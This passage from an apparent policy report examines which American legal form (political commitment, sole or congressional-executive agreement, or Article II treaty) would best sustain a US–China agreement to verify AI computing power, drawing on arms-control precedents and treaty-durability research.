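Chinese diplomats are the most likely to negotiate with the Americans, but they have little power over the agencies that manage AI. According to the Asia Society Center for China Analysis, the foreign ministry lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct those agencies. China's AI safety association, founded in 2025, is a network of research institutes and does not test models itself.

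American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and the foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese side. The talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. The center attributes this mainly to their reliance on general diplomats instead of institutions with technical expertise and authority over AI. For compute verification, China would need an office that could order a chip manufacturer to open its records and persuade the army to accept the result, and probably only the Party leadership could create one.

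## Whether treaties last longer: the cases compared and the statistics

Legal form is only loosely related to survival in nine of the arrangements the United States has made since 1972 to limit weapons or control nuclear material.

| Arrangement | American form | American participation | How it ended | Approval a president needed to leave | Inspections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABM Treaty | Article II treaty | 1972–2002, 30 years | George W. Bush withdrew | None | No inspectors; satellites carried on |
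| INF Treaty | Article II treaty | 1988–2019, 31 years | Donald Trump withdrew | None | Ended on schedule in 2001, after 13 years |
| Open Skies Treaty | Article II treaty | 2002–2020, almost 19 years | Trump withdrew | None, though a 2019 law required 120 days' notice to Congress | American flights over Russia ended |
| Moscow Treaty | Article II treaty | 2003–2011, almost 8 years | New START replaced it | None | None of its own |
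| New START | Article II treaty | 2011–2026, 15 years | Expired | None | Stopped in 2020, after nine years |
| Uranium purchase agreement | Executive agreement | 1993–2013, almost 21 years | Russia completed its deliveries | None | Not needed after the last delivery |
| US–China nuclear agreements | Congressional-executive agreements | Since 1985, almost 41 years | Still in force | Disputed; no president has tried | Visits to supplied items, on terms signed in 1998 |
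| Agreed Framework | Political commitment | 1994–2002, 8 years | Both sides stopped performing | None | Inspectors left in December 2002 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Political commitment | 2015–2018, almost 3 years | Trump withdrew | None | Extra access lasted until February 2021 |

Eight of the nine have ended, and no president needed a vote in Congress to end any of them. But presidents withdrew from only four. Three others ended on schedule or were replaced by a successor, and the Agreed Framework collapsed.

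The ratified treaties mostly lasted longer than the political commitments, but the gap is smaller in years of inspection, which is what would matter for an agreement on computing power. Inspectors worked for 13 years under the INF Treaty and nine under New START. Under the political commitments, inspectors had about five years of extra access in Iran and eight years at the frozen plants in North Korea. American monitors were in Russia for most of the two decades of the uranium deal, which the Senate never voted on.

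The comparison is also unfair because the partners differ. Every ratified treaty in the table included Russia or the Soviet Union, which could respond to an American exit by building more missiles. Both political commitments involved a much weaker country with which the United States had no diplomatic relations. Russia is the only partner that appears both with and without Senate consent, and the uranium deal, which did not have that consent, outlasted three of the five treaties. It is impossible to separate the effect of legal form from the effect of the partner using nine famous cases, but it might be possible using several thousand ordinary agreements.

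### How survival analysis works

Legal scholar Julian Nyarko collected those ordinary agreements for *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, published in the *American Journal of International Law* in 2019. His source was *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's official list of binding agreements. A companion guide records which agreements have dropped off the list since the previous edition, and Nyarko treated an agreement as over when it dropped off.

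Most of the agreements were still on the list when his data ended in 2012, so their full lifespans were unknown. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They use survival analysis, which calculates the share of patients alive at the start of each period who died during it.

Of ten imaginary agreements, two end within five years, so 80% survive that period. Three of the remaining eight are only five years old when the records stop. One of the other five ends before it is ten years old, so 80% of those five survive the second period. The estimated chance of lasting ten years is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. A simple count would give 70%, because only three of the ten ended, but it would assume that the three young agreements all reach ten years. Leaving those three out would give 57% (four of seven) and discard the evidence that they survived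 their first five years.

To compare treaties with executive agreements, Nyarko used a standard model in which

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × e^(β*x*)

Here *h*(*t*) is the hazard, roughly the chance that an agreement still in force at age *t* ends in the following year. The baseline *h*₀(*t*) can rise or fall with age. The variable *x* is 1 for an Article II treaty and 0 for an executive agreement, and the researcher estimates β from the data. If β is zero, the form of the agreement makes no difference to the hazard. If β is −1.2, then e^β is about 0.3, so a treaty's hazard is about 30% of that of a similar executive agreement. If the executive agreement has a 3% chance of ending in a given year, the treaty has a 0.9% chance.

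### The estimated gap

Nyarko's data cover 7,966 agreements from 1982 to 2012, of which roughly 400, or about 5%, were Article II treaties. He added controls for the president who signed, the subject, the partner country and whether one party held both the White House and Congress. He also controlled for the president's support in the Senate, measured either by seats or by a score that combined seats with party discipline. Treaties lasted longer in every version of the model, and also in a different model designed for annual data.

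The working paper gives a typical treaty a 15% chance of ending by 2012 and a typical executive agreement a 50% chance, and the published article repeats those figures. They are probably mislabelled cumulative hazards, which add up the risks over time and come out higher than the true probability because an agreement can end only once. Converting them with 1 − e^(−*H*), where *H* is the cumulative hazard, gives probabilities of 14% and 39%, close to the 14% and 40% that Nyarko reads off the survival curves in the working paper. The gap is still large, but the chance that an executive agreement ended is closer to 40% than 50%.

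The "typical" agreement was a defence agreement with Mexico under Ronald Reagan. Only 1% of defence agreements were treaties, so the estimate for a defence treaty depends heavily on how long treaties on other subjects lasted.

In a short summary, Nyarko describes the comparison as one between treaties and congressional-executive agreements, but the official list does not distinguish congressional-executive agreements from sole executive agreements. Older counts suggest that sole executive agreements made up only 5% or 6% of the total. To check whether they explained the gap, Nyarko assumed that the shortest-lived executive agreements were all sole ones and removed them, up to a tenth of the total. The gap remained, so it seems to hold for congressional-executive agreements as a group.

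The two versions of the study differ most in how they explain the gap. The working paper attributed it to the political effort needed to win two thirds of the Senate, which a president would make only for a promise worth keeping. If so, the gap should be widest for treaties made when the president had little Senate support. Nyarko estimated a β of −1.32 for those years and −1.17 for years of stronger support. The difference is in the predicted direction but small, and he called the evidence preliminary. The published article omits both this test and the explanation.

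For anyone designing a new agreement, a more useful test compares congressional-executive agreements by when Congress approved them. *Introduction to the Symposium on Julian Nyarko, “Giving the Treaty a Purpose”* (Cohen, 2019) reports that agreements Congress approved after the negotiations may last about as long as Article II treaties, while those made under advance authority tend to end sooner. Holding a vote on the particular agreement might therefore matter more than whether the Senate or both houses hold it.

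### Hathaway's case for the other form

The study was partly an answer to *Treaties' End* (2008), in which the Yale law professor Hathaway argued that the United States should do almost everything by congressional-executive agreement. One of her reasons was that promises made this way are more reliable.

Her argument is partly about what happens after ratification. Many treaties have no effect in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out, and that law needs a majority in both houses. A president can win 67 votes in the Senate, ratify the treaty, and then fail to get the law or stop trying. With a congressional-executive agreement, Congress can approve the text and pass the necessary law in the same vote.

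Presidents have an established practice of withdrawing from Article II treaties on their own, but an agreement that rests on a statute is harder to abandon because a president cannot repeal a statute. Hathaway concluded that a president would "on the whole" find it more difficult to leave a congressional-executive agreement than a treaty. The mirror principle in *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* would make that difficulty a legal constraint.

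Hathaway's critics answered that treaties and congressional-executive agreements were about equally strong. In *Creating Strong International Commitments* (Opinio Juris, 2008), Hathaway agreed that this was the only point in dispute and defended the claim that congressional-executive agreements *can* be stronger. Withdrawal clauses reduce that advantage, because a president can use them whatever form the agreement took under US law. In a random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations, 70% had such a clause.

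Hathaway and Nyarko compared different things, so their seemingly conflicting results could both be right. Swaine points out in *Samsons or Methuselahs?* (2019) that Hathaway compared treaties that need a further law with the rare congressional-executive agreements that Congress approves after negotiation. Nyarko compared treaties with executive agreements of every kind, most of which rest on authority given in advance. Nyarko's published article did identify agreements approved afterwards, by taking Hathaway's list of statutes and looking for related agreements from the two years before each one. But such agreements are few, and some of the statutes had not approved any particular agreement. With so little data, Nyarko could easily have missed a real difference in either direction.

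His data also cannot be used to test her point about legislation. As Swaine notes, a treaty stays in force whether or not Congress passes the law needed to carry it out. A ratified treaty on computing power could remain on the State Department's list for decades while American companies had no legal duty to let an inspector in.

### Agreements that were meant to end

Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, thinks the study leaves out the most important variable, how long the parties meant the agreement to last. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019) gives the example of American food aid. The United States and Taiwan made four agreements on surplus farm goods between the mid-1950s and 1967, each with a new list of products and quantities. The terms changed with supply and demand, but the cooperation continued. Nyarko's method would count a series like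 that as several short-lived agreements instead of one long success.

A fixed term can even make a deal possible. Under the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, exporting countries accepted quotas to keep coffee prices up. Brazil wanted to lock in its large share, while African producers, whose output was growing, wanted room to expand. They could agree because the quotas would last only a few years. Governments renegotiated them three times, and by 1983 Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2% to 30.8%.

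Koremenos argues that governments choose fixed terms when they cannot predict how the costs and benefits of a deal will change. She tested this on a random sample of 234 agreements from around the world, 76 of which included the United States. Among the American ones, executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to deal with unpredictable subjects and to have an end date. That could explain at least part of the gap in how long the two last, even if governments were equally committed to both.

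She also doubts that a permanent treaty is a deeper promise than a temporary one. The United States ratified the convention against racial discrimination with no end date, but in her view it required less change in American behaviour than the coffee quotas did. (The coffee agreement was itself an Article II treaty, so her point is about length and not about form.)

Nyarko anticipated some of this, arguing in the article that an end date can reflect doubts about whether a party will keep its word, so a planned ending still provides some information about reliability. That is fair in some cases, since a government that distrusts its partner may well ask for a short trial. But Swaine replies that nobody knows how often distrust explains an end date, or which party the doubts concern.

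The controls for subject help only a little, because the categories are broad. Nyarko merged 197 official subjects into 38 groups. His trade group combines agreements on coffee, copper and wine with agreements on investment disputes and world trade rules, even though these agreements have very different natural lifespans. To answer Koremenos properly, a researcher would need to read each agreement, record its planned length, and count only the ones that ended early.

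### What dropping off the list measures

*Treaties in Force* does not record why an agreement is no longer listed. Swaine notes that the United States or its partner may have withdrawn, the agreement may have expired, or the parties may have agreed to end or replace it. Only an American withdrawal bears directly on whether other countries can rely on the United States. He adds that agreements can stay on the list after one side has started violating them or both have forgotten about them.

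The arms treaties illustrate both problems. START I expired in December 2009 at the end of its term, and Nyarko's notes record its removal from the list. The INF and Open Skies treaties would both count as surviving in 2012, although inspections under the INF Treaty had stopped eleven years earlier and Trump would leave it seven years later. The 1985 nuclear agreement with China would count as fully in force during the twelve years when no American company could export anything under it.

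American withdrawals must account for very few of the endings in the study. Roughly 1,600 of the 7,966 agreements, about a fifth, had ended by 2012. Swaine and Sean Murphy, in their reply to Koh, counted about two dozen agreements that presidents have left on their own since 1979. Even if all of those were in the data, they would be only about one in 65 of the endings. Nyarko may have correctly measured how long American agreements stay in force, but his results are weak evidence of how often a new president abandons a predecessor's promise, which is what a Chinese negotiator would worry about.

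### Which promises become treaties

Even if the official list recorded why each agreement ended, and treaties still lasted longer, their legal form might not be the cause. Presidents do not choose the form at random. They may send the Senate the promises they already expect the country to keep.

A made-up set of 100 agreements shows how much difference this could make. Twenty deal with permanent needs, such as returning fugitives, and 5% of those end within thirty years. The other 80 deal with temporary needs, such as a loan of ships, and 60% of those end in that time. If the president sends ten of the permanent kind to the Senate as treaties and makes the other 90 as executive agreements, 5% of the treaties will end within thirty years, against 54% of the executive agreements, even though the Senate's consent had no effect on how long any agreement lasted.

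Controlling for subject removes some of this bias. For example, it mostly avoids comparing extradition agreements, almost all of which are treaties, with agreements on food aid. But selection can happen within a subject too. Nyarko's defence group includes NATO, the Open Skies Treaty, and agreements on evacuations and naval vessels, and an arrangement about a particular ship is likely to end sooner than an alliance.

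Part of the selection happens in the Senate. A treaty that cannot get 67 votes there never enters the data, so the treaties in Nyarko's sample had broad support from the beginning. Barack Obama's Iran deal did not have enough support to be one of them. Agreements with as much support as these treaties had might have lasted just as long in another form.

The political scientist Lisa Martin considers this kind of selection the main advantage of a treaty. In her model, winning the Senate's consent takes time and concessions, so only a president who means to comply will seek it. A foreign government can then learn something about the president's intentions from the choice of form, even if the form itself has no effect. Martin found some support for the model in 4,953 agreements from 1980 to 1999, in which presidents tended to use treaties for the more valuable relationships.

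Her model assumes that the president chooses the form, and Swaine shows that this is often wrong. Scholars usually cite three cases in which a foreign government supposedly wanted a treaty as proof of American commitment. In two of them, SALT II and the Moscow Treaty, American senators insisted on the Article II route. In the third, a deal over American bases, the Philippines did ask for a vote in the US Senate. The United States resisted, and the Philippine Senate rejected the deal anyway. When senators impose the form, the choice reflects their determination to protect the Senate's role more than the president's intentions.

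Cohen suggests that presidents may sometimes do the opposite of what Martin expects, and risk a Senate vote when they have little to lose. The Obama administration submitted the UN convention on disability rights as a treaty and promoted it as a codification of existing US law. It avoided a ratification vote on the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement, which it cared about more. If that pattern is common, treaties may last partly because they require less of their parties.

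Selection does not rule out a real effect, because the Senate's procedure can also create new support. Obama's concessions over New START, for example, left 13 Republican senators with a vote of their own to defend. Nyarko's data cannot show how much of the gap comes from this support and how much from presidents and senators picking promises that would have lasted anyway. In the published article, he warns against reading the result as cause and effect.

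### The agreements missing from the data

The study omits political commitments because *Treaties in Force* lists only binding agreements. This is a large omission. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022) argues that non-binding agreements increasingly overshadow both treaties and executive agreements. The omitted commitments include the Iran deal, the Agreed Framework and the AI incident channel of September 2026.

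People who cite Nyarko's result as proof that a treaty would have saved the Iran deal are therefore going beyond his evidence. A simple count of how long political commitments last would not reliably show whether they are less durable than executive agreements, even if that seems likely. Governments also use political commitments for trials, joint statements and crises, where they may have wanted only a short-lived arrangement, so the count would have the same problem that Koremenos found with food aid.

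## American legal forms for a compute verification agreement

Private companies own most of the advanced AI chips in the United States, so a president who promised China that those chips could be inspected would be promising access to buildings the government does not control. None of the four American legal forms provides that access automatically.

The strictest proposals would need a great deal of it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a US–China agreement. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards AI that surpasses humans at everything. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100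 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips at those sites. These rules would probably affect many universities as well as the large AI companies. An agreement limited to the biggest data centres would cover far fewer owners, but most would still be private.

### Why inspecting companies probably needs a statute

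In 1952 President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him give them back because no law had authorised the seizure. Courts still use the test from Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in that case (Congressional Research Service, *Congress and the Scope of the President's Article II Foreign Policy Authorities*, 2025). A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, weakest when Congress has prohibited it, and uncertain when Congress has said nothing. A presidential order to admit Chinese inspectors to a private data centre would, at best, fall into the uncertain category.

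A ratified treaty might not be enough either, because many treaties have no effect in American courts until Congress passes a law to implement them. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not make Texas obey a judgment of the International Court of Justice, although the Senate had approved the treaties on which the judgment was based. Negotiators could try to write a treaty that took effect directly in American law, but it still could not appropriate money, and most lawyers think it could not create criminal penalties for a company that refused to admit inspectors.

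The Constitution also protects business premises from unreasonable searches. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that a workplace safety inspector needed a warrant to enter a plumbing and electrical firm whose owner had turned him away. The Court makes an exception for a few closely regulated trades, such as mining and gun dealing, but in 2015 it refused to add hotels. Data centres would probably not qualify for this exception, so an inspection system would need a procedure for getting warrants.

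The Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors visit private chemical plants, is the best precedent. The Senate consented to it in April 1997, but Congress passed the law to carry it out only in October 1998, and inspections of American industry did not begin until 2000. If a plant's owner refuses a routine inspection, the government asks a judge for an administrative warrant. Another member country that suspects cheating can demand a challenge inspection at short notice, and if the owner refuses, the judge must find probable cause, the same standard as for a criminal search. American officials might struggle to meet that standard for a data centre if the suspicion came from Chinese intelligence that Beijing would not share.

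The chemical weapons law also lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. Copying that provision into a compute law would reassure the Pentagon, but China could give itself the same right to refuse inspections.

Companies would want protection for their trade secrets. The Supreme Court has treated these as property since 1984, so the government might owe compensation if an inspector leaked a chip design or a trained model's weights. The law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention allows firms to bring such claims against the United States. An AI company's claim could be much larger, since its most valuable asset might fit on a few storage drives.

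A president could get inspectors into some data centres without a new law. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, Soviet inspectors were stationed at a Utah factory owned by Hercules, a defence contractor with strong reasons to cooperate. A president could similarly write inspections into government contracts with data centre builders or leases of federal land to them. But a company that wanted to avoid inspectors could turn down the contract or lease.

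Existing statutes might help the government obtain records. The Defense Production Act lets officials demand information and inspect premises when needed to administer the Act. Joe Biden relied on it in October 2023 to require companies to report very large training runs and computing clusters. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his second term. Using the Act to bring in Chinese inspectors would stretch it much further.

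Under the U.S. Code, the secretary of state may plan "inspections and control systems" for arms control and prepare to fund them, but may put them into effect only "as authorized by law". This provision may not cover AI chips, but a company's lawyers would cite it.

### Whether computing power counts as armaments

Section 2573 of title 22 bars the president and other officials from acting under any statute to "obligate the United States to reduce or limit the Armed Forces or armaments" in a militarily significant way, except through an Article II treaty or further legislation. Congress passed the original rule in 1961 and added the military significance test in 1994. Nobody appears to have tested in court whether the rule covers computing power.

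There is a reasonable case that the rule covers limits on AI training. The same chapter of the U.S. Code, *Arms Control and Disarmament*, defines arms control as applying to "armaments of all kinds". Armed forces use AI to analyse intelligence and help choose targets, so a limit on training could leave the United States militarily weaker, much as a limit on missiles could. Congress wrote the rule to stop presidents from bargaining away military strength on their own, and that purpose would seem to extend to the computers on which the Pentagon increasingly depends.

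On the other side, armaments are weapons in ordinary English, and the same chip can be used to train a targeting system one week and run a customer service chatbot the next. Congress also seems to have distinguished armaments from technology with military uses, because another section of the chapter, on which programmes agencies must report to the secretary of state, lists "technology with potential military application" separately from armaments. Finally, the rule covers the armaments "of the United States", and companies own most of the chips.

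Whether the rule applies probably depends on what the agreement does. A registry and inspections would limit nothing, so they should fall outside it. A cap on commercial training that exempted the military would probably fall outside it too, though the argument for that would be weaker if the Pentagon bought its AI from the capped companies. A cap on the Pentagon's own clusters would very likely be covered. Negotiators could avoid the problem by exempting military computing on both sides, but then China could move forbidden work into army data centres.

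A president who wanted to act alone could get around section 2573 in two ways. The section applies to actions under a statute, so the president could claim to be using constitutional powers instead. That fits the section's wording but defeats its purpose, and a judge might well decide that the president was defying Congress. The section also covers only limits that "obligate" the United States, so the president could make a political commitment instead.

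Even if computing power counts as armaments, section 2573 does not require a treaty, because it allows legislation instead. The only binding form it rules out is the sole executive agreement.

### The Interim Agreement of 1972

Congress used the legislative route in 1972 for the first limits on long-range nuclear missiles. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two documents in Moscow on 26 May, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and the *Interim Agreement* (1972), often called SALT I after the talks that produced it. The Interim Agreement barred both countries from starting to build fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July. A protocol capped missile launchers on submarines at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. The agreement would last five years, and each side would check the other's compliance with satellites and similar means, without inspectors.

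The Department of State (1972) recommended sending the treaty to the Senate. It suggested that both houses approve the Interim Agreement by joint resolution, which is an ordinary law, because the agreement was "limited in scope and time" and would only hold forces steady while negotiators worked on a fuller treaty.

The House passed the resolution on 18 August by 330 votes to 7, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 566*. In the Senate, Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, objected to the higher Soviet numbers. Nixon's officials answered that better American technology made up for them, and the Congressional Record (1972) quotes Jackson's reply: "You cannot freeze technology". He proposed an amendment asking that no future treaty set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. Voteview records that the Senate adopted it by 56 to 35, and the House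 accepted the Senate's version by 308 to 4. Nixon signed the resolution (U.S. Congress, 1972) on 30 September.

Jackson's remark applies even more strongly to AI. A cap on the number of chips would restrict AI training less each year as designers made chips faster and researchers found ways to train the same model with fewer of them.

The Interim Agreement is a sound legal precedent for approving arms control agreements by ordinary majorities, but politically it was an easy case. The Senate had approved the ABM Treaty by 88 to 2 six weeks earlier, so Nixon could probably have won a two-thirds vote for the Interim Agreement as well. The joint resolution also saved no time, since both agreements entered into force on 3 October. When the Senate approved New START in 2010, it tried to discourage further use of this route by declaring that later agreements making militarily significant cuts should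 come to it as Article II treaties. The declaration does not bind a president or the House, but a president would need many of the same senators to pass a joint resolution.

The agreement expired in October 1977, before the next treaty was ready, but the two governments separately announced that they would keep observing its limits. Jimmy Carter's administration treated the American announcement as a nonbinding statement of policy. The United States observed the limits until 1986, when Ronald Reagan abandoned them. They had lasted nearly 14 years, through three changes of president, and for more than eight of those years they were only a political commitment. Neither side had to admit inspectors to keep the limits in place, but a compute agreement would require that.

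### What each form would take

A president could announce a political commitment on compute at the end of a summit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the State Department has cited only the president's constitutional authority for the non-binding instruments it has reported to Congress. The commitment could set up exchanges of chip sales data and trial visits to companies that volunteered. Agencies would have to pay for the work from existing funds.

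Congress might learn little about a non-binding agreement. GAO (2026) found that the State Department reported nearly a third of 311 agreements and non-binding instruments late between October 2023 and March 2025. The reporting law exempts non-binding instruments made under military or intelligence authorities, and the Congressional Research Service thinks the law may not require officials to write down an oral one. The understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi Jinping reached in Shenzhen could fall into both gaps.

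A later president could end a political commitment with a memorandum. On 20 January 2025, hours after taking office, Trump withdrew the support that Biden's administration had given in 2021 to an international deal on taxing large companies. *President Trump Begins Second Term* notes that the deal was a political commitment and that the United States had passed no law to carry it out.

A sole executive agreement could also be ready as soon as the negotiators finished. According to the Congressional Research Service, the State Department has recently relied on the president's powers alone for a security agreement with Ukraine and for agreements with Italy and Estonia on protecting classified information. Courts have mostly upheld such agreements when they settled financial claims against foreign governments, a very different subject from data centre inspections. A president could offer access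 to the government's own computers, within the limits of secrecy laws, but private companies would have to consent. The money would again come from existing budgets. If the agreement had a withdrawal clause, the next president could use it without anyone else's approval.

Congress could close this route in advance, as it has sometimes done by prohibiting presidents from joining a particular agreement without either the Senate's consent or a statute. It can also approve an agreement afterwards. The Biden administration made a trade agreement with Taiwan in June 2023 without advance approval, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* records. Two months later, Congress passed a law that approved it and set conditions for the next one. Congress could likewise approve a compute agreement that the president had made alone.

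With a congressional-executive agreement, one law could approve the text, give inspectors the power to enter, fund the work and set penalties for refusal. The Interim Agreement took four months from signature to entry into force. A contested agreement would take longer. Congress approved the North American Free Trade Agreement, for example, eleven months after the three governments signed it. A later president might be able to withdraw by giving notice, though the power to do so is more doubtful than for a treaty, and the inspection law would remain in force until Congress repealed it.

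An Article II treaty would be the slowest of the four. The Senate took more than eight months to consent to New START, which needed little new domestic law. A compute treaty would also need both houses to pass an inspection law. Presidents often wait for such a law before ratifying, to avoid putting the country in breach. The United States signed its version of the IAEA's Additional Protocol in 1998. The Senate approved it in 2004, Congress passed the implementing law in 2006, and the protocol entered into force in 2009. At that pace, a compute treaty signed in 2027 would take effect in 2037 or 2038.

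Some drafts allow far less time. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives governments 120 days after entry into force to find their large chip clusters and move them into declared sites. Congress would have to pass a law granting the necessary powers before the president ratified the treaty. Members would pay for a new international agency through assessed contributions, and Congress would have to appropriate the American share regardless of what the Senate had promised.

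### A law modelled on section 123

Congress could also pass a framework law before any agreement existed, as it did for nuclear exports with section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. A version for compute might work like this:

1. Congress authorises the president to make verification agreements that meet certain standards. These could include equal access for both sides, protection for chip designs and models, and inspections that continue through any notice period.
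2. The president sends Congress each agreement, with an assessment of how well American agencies could detect cheating. Congress reviews it on the section 123 timetable, and an agreement that meets every standard takes effect unless Congress blocks it.
3. The same law requires owners to register large clusters, creates a warrant procedure for inspections and lets companies claim compensation for leaked secrets.
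4. It puts one agency in charge and authorises its budget.

The Asia Society Center for China Analysis lists nine American bodies with some role in governing advanced AI, including the National Security Agency and the Treasury, and finds that none is clearly responsible for testing models or for diplomacy with China. Putting one agency in charge would solve this problem. Congress could have the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency escort inspectors, since it already accompanies foreign arms inspectors at American sites.

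This model's main advantage is that American companies and agencies could start building the registry while diplomats were still negotiating. Its weakness is that an agreement can take effect if Congress does nothing. Agreements made under advance authority seem to end sooner than those Congress approves afterwards, and senators who never voted for an agreement can oppose it later without contradicting their own vote. Congress could address this by requiring a resolution of approval for every compute agreement, though this would make each one harder to conclude.

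### A hostile president in January 2029

Trump's term ends at noon on 20 January 2029, so an agreement made in 2027 would have less than two years under the president who made it. Suppose his successor has campaigned against it and, on the first day in office, gives the six months' notice required to end the binding versions. Suppose also that Congress passed an inspection law for the treaty and the congressional-executive agreement but not for the other two forms.

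| Form | What the president can end on 20 January | What ends on 20 July, after notice | What only Congress can end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political commitment | The whole commitment, and any executive orders that carry it out | Nothing | Nothing |
| Sole executive agreement | Executive orders that carry it out | The American obligation to China | Nothing |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Executive orders that add to the inspection law | The American obligation to China, unless a court finds that the president needed Congress | The registry, inspection powers and penalties in the law |
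| Article II treaty | Executive orders that add to the inspection law | The American obligation to China | The registry, inspection powers and penalties in the separate law |

The last two rows are almost the same. The main difference is that withdrawal from the congressional-executive agreement might lead to a lawsuit, which the president could well win under current practice. The inspection law distinguishes these two forms from the others.

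Under all four forms, a determined president could stop inspections on the first day, lawfully or not, because the executive branch issues the inspectors' visas and provides their escorts. If Congress had copied the national security exception from the chemical weapons law, the president could turn inspectors away without breaking American law. The president might also withhold the funding. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump withhold about $4 billion in foreign aid that Congress had approved, while a lawsuit over it continued. If the United States stopped inspections, China would presumably stop admitting American inspectors.

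The inspection law would still be worth having. American companies would have to keep registering their chips unless Congress had made that duty expire with the agreement. A later president who wanted to rejoin could then offer a continuous record of American chips. Repealing the law would take a majority in both houses and, in practice, usually 60 votes in the Senate, which a new president's party seldom has.

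The date would also cause trouble for technical reasons. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. If that effort began with an agreement in 2027, it would finish in 2032. The new president would be judging an unfinished system and could fairly say that it did not yet work.

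### Sixty-seven votes in the new Senate

Democrats gained nine Senate seats in the November elections and will hold 56 of 100 seats when the new Senate meets in January 2027, according to the Associated Press's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026). They also won back the House. If every senator voted and every Democrat supported a compute treaty, it would need 11 Republican votes.

That number is possible, since Barack Obama won 13 Republican votes for New START. A Republican president might do better, because senators of his own party would find it harder to call the treaty weak. Nixon and Reagan both faced Democratic Senates, which approved the ABM and INF treaties almost unanimously. But Trump is reluctant to accept limits on AI, and Democrats might not want to give him a diplomatic success, or to trust China with American data centres.

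Company support could matter as much as party. In 2022 the Senate voted 69 to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour, for an agreement to phase down the climate-warming gases used in air conditioners. American chemical manufacturers had lobbied for it because they made the substitutes. AI companies would see less to gain from inspections, though some might accept them if their Chinese rivals had to do the same.

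A joint resolution approving a congressional-executive agreement usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so supporters would have to find four Republicans instead of 11, and then win a majority in the House. With a treaty, they would still need those votes to pass the inspection law, plus seven more senators to approve the treaty itself.

Those seven votes could decide which legal form is possible. The UN convention on disability rights got 61 votes in December 2012 and failed. If a compute agreement had similar support, the only options would be a congressional-executive agreement or no agreement. If 67 votes were available, a treaty would provide some insurance, because more Republicans would have committed themselves to it and the Senate would have no complaint about being bypassed. But it would give China little extra legal protection against a later president.

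### Whether to start with a political commitment

The best argument for starting informally is that nobody yet knows which checks will work. Two governments could test a registry on a few thousand chips, learn how much inspectors need to see, and change the rules by exchanging letters. American diplomats argued more generally to a UN legal body in 2025 that non-binding instruments offer flexibility where governments do not need legal rights and obligations. Harack and colleagues include gradual implementation among their recommended practices, and Scher and colleagues describe a staged path to their much stricter agreement.

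Starting with an informal agreement could also attract support from people who want nothing binding and would fight a treaty. *AI Dialogue with China*, from R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, for example, recommends talks, voluntary norms and crisis channels but no enforceable limits. It argues that formal limits hurt the side that keeps them, citing Japan's exit from the naval treaties of the 1920s and the Soviet Union's secret violations of the Biological Weapons Convention. It adds that AI has no equivalent of a warship's tonnage. That is true of a model's abilities but much less true of chips, which inspectors can count. The biological convention is also a poor guide to an agreement with inspections, because it had none.

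Binding agreements can be more flexible than this argument assumes. New START let a joint commission change technical procedures without going back to the Senate, provided the two countries' basic rights and duties stayed the same. The State Department has used the Chemical Weapons Convention and its inspection law as authority for later executive agreements on testing laboratories. Negotiators could put the duty to admit inspectors in the main text and the methods in an annex. The draft on the book's website goes much further, letting the agency's director change the limits on training immediately in an emergency. The change would last 30 days, after which a 15-member council could keep it by majority vote. The United States would have one of the 15 votes, and it is hard to imagine 67 senators agreeing to that.

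People who insist on a treaty have a good argument against starting small, which is that the first step may be the only one taken. A political commitment cannot force unwilling companies to open their data centres, so a trial would include only volunteers and reveal little about cheating. Once it was running, leaders could claim success and put off the harder votes. Another objection to smaller first steps, made on the book's website, is that the danger is already clear and waiting is unlikely to make it much clearer. For readers who share that view, five years of trials would use up the time in which an agreement could help. Pursuing a treaty would also show early whether the American political system supports inspections, before China had revealed anything about its own chips.

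Insisting on a treaty makes most sense for the strictest agreements. A ban on large training runs would halt much of the work of some of the world's richest companies, and would probably not survive an election without broad support from both parties. A registry with limited inspections is less demanding and could reasonably start sooner. For that, it would be sensible to make the political commitment in 2027 and ask Congress for the inspection law at the same time. The new Senate might pass the law with four Republican votes, and the inspection powers would then be in place for whichever binding form came later.

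## Clauses, statutes and hardware that make leaving costly

A new American president could stop inspections on the first day in office, whichever legal form the agreement took. Negotiators could try to discourage this with long notice periods, laws against leaving the agreement, chips that lock without both governments' approval, or data centres on foreign soil. The legal measures have precedents, but most of the technical ones exist only in research papers.

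### Two proposals for how a country could leave

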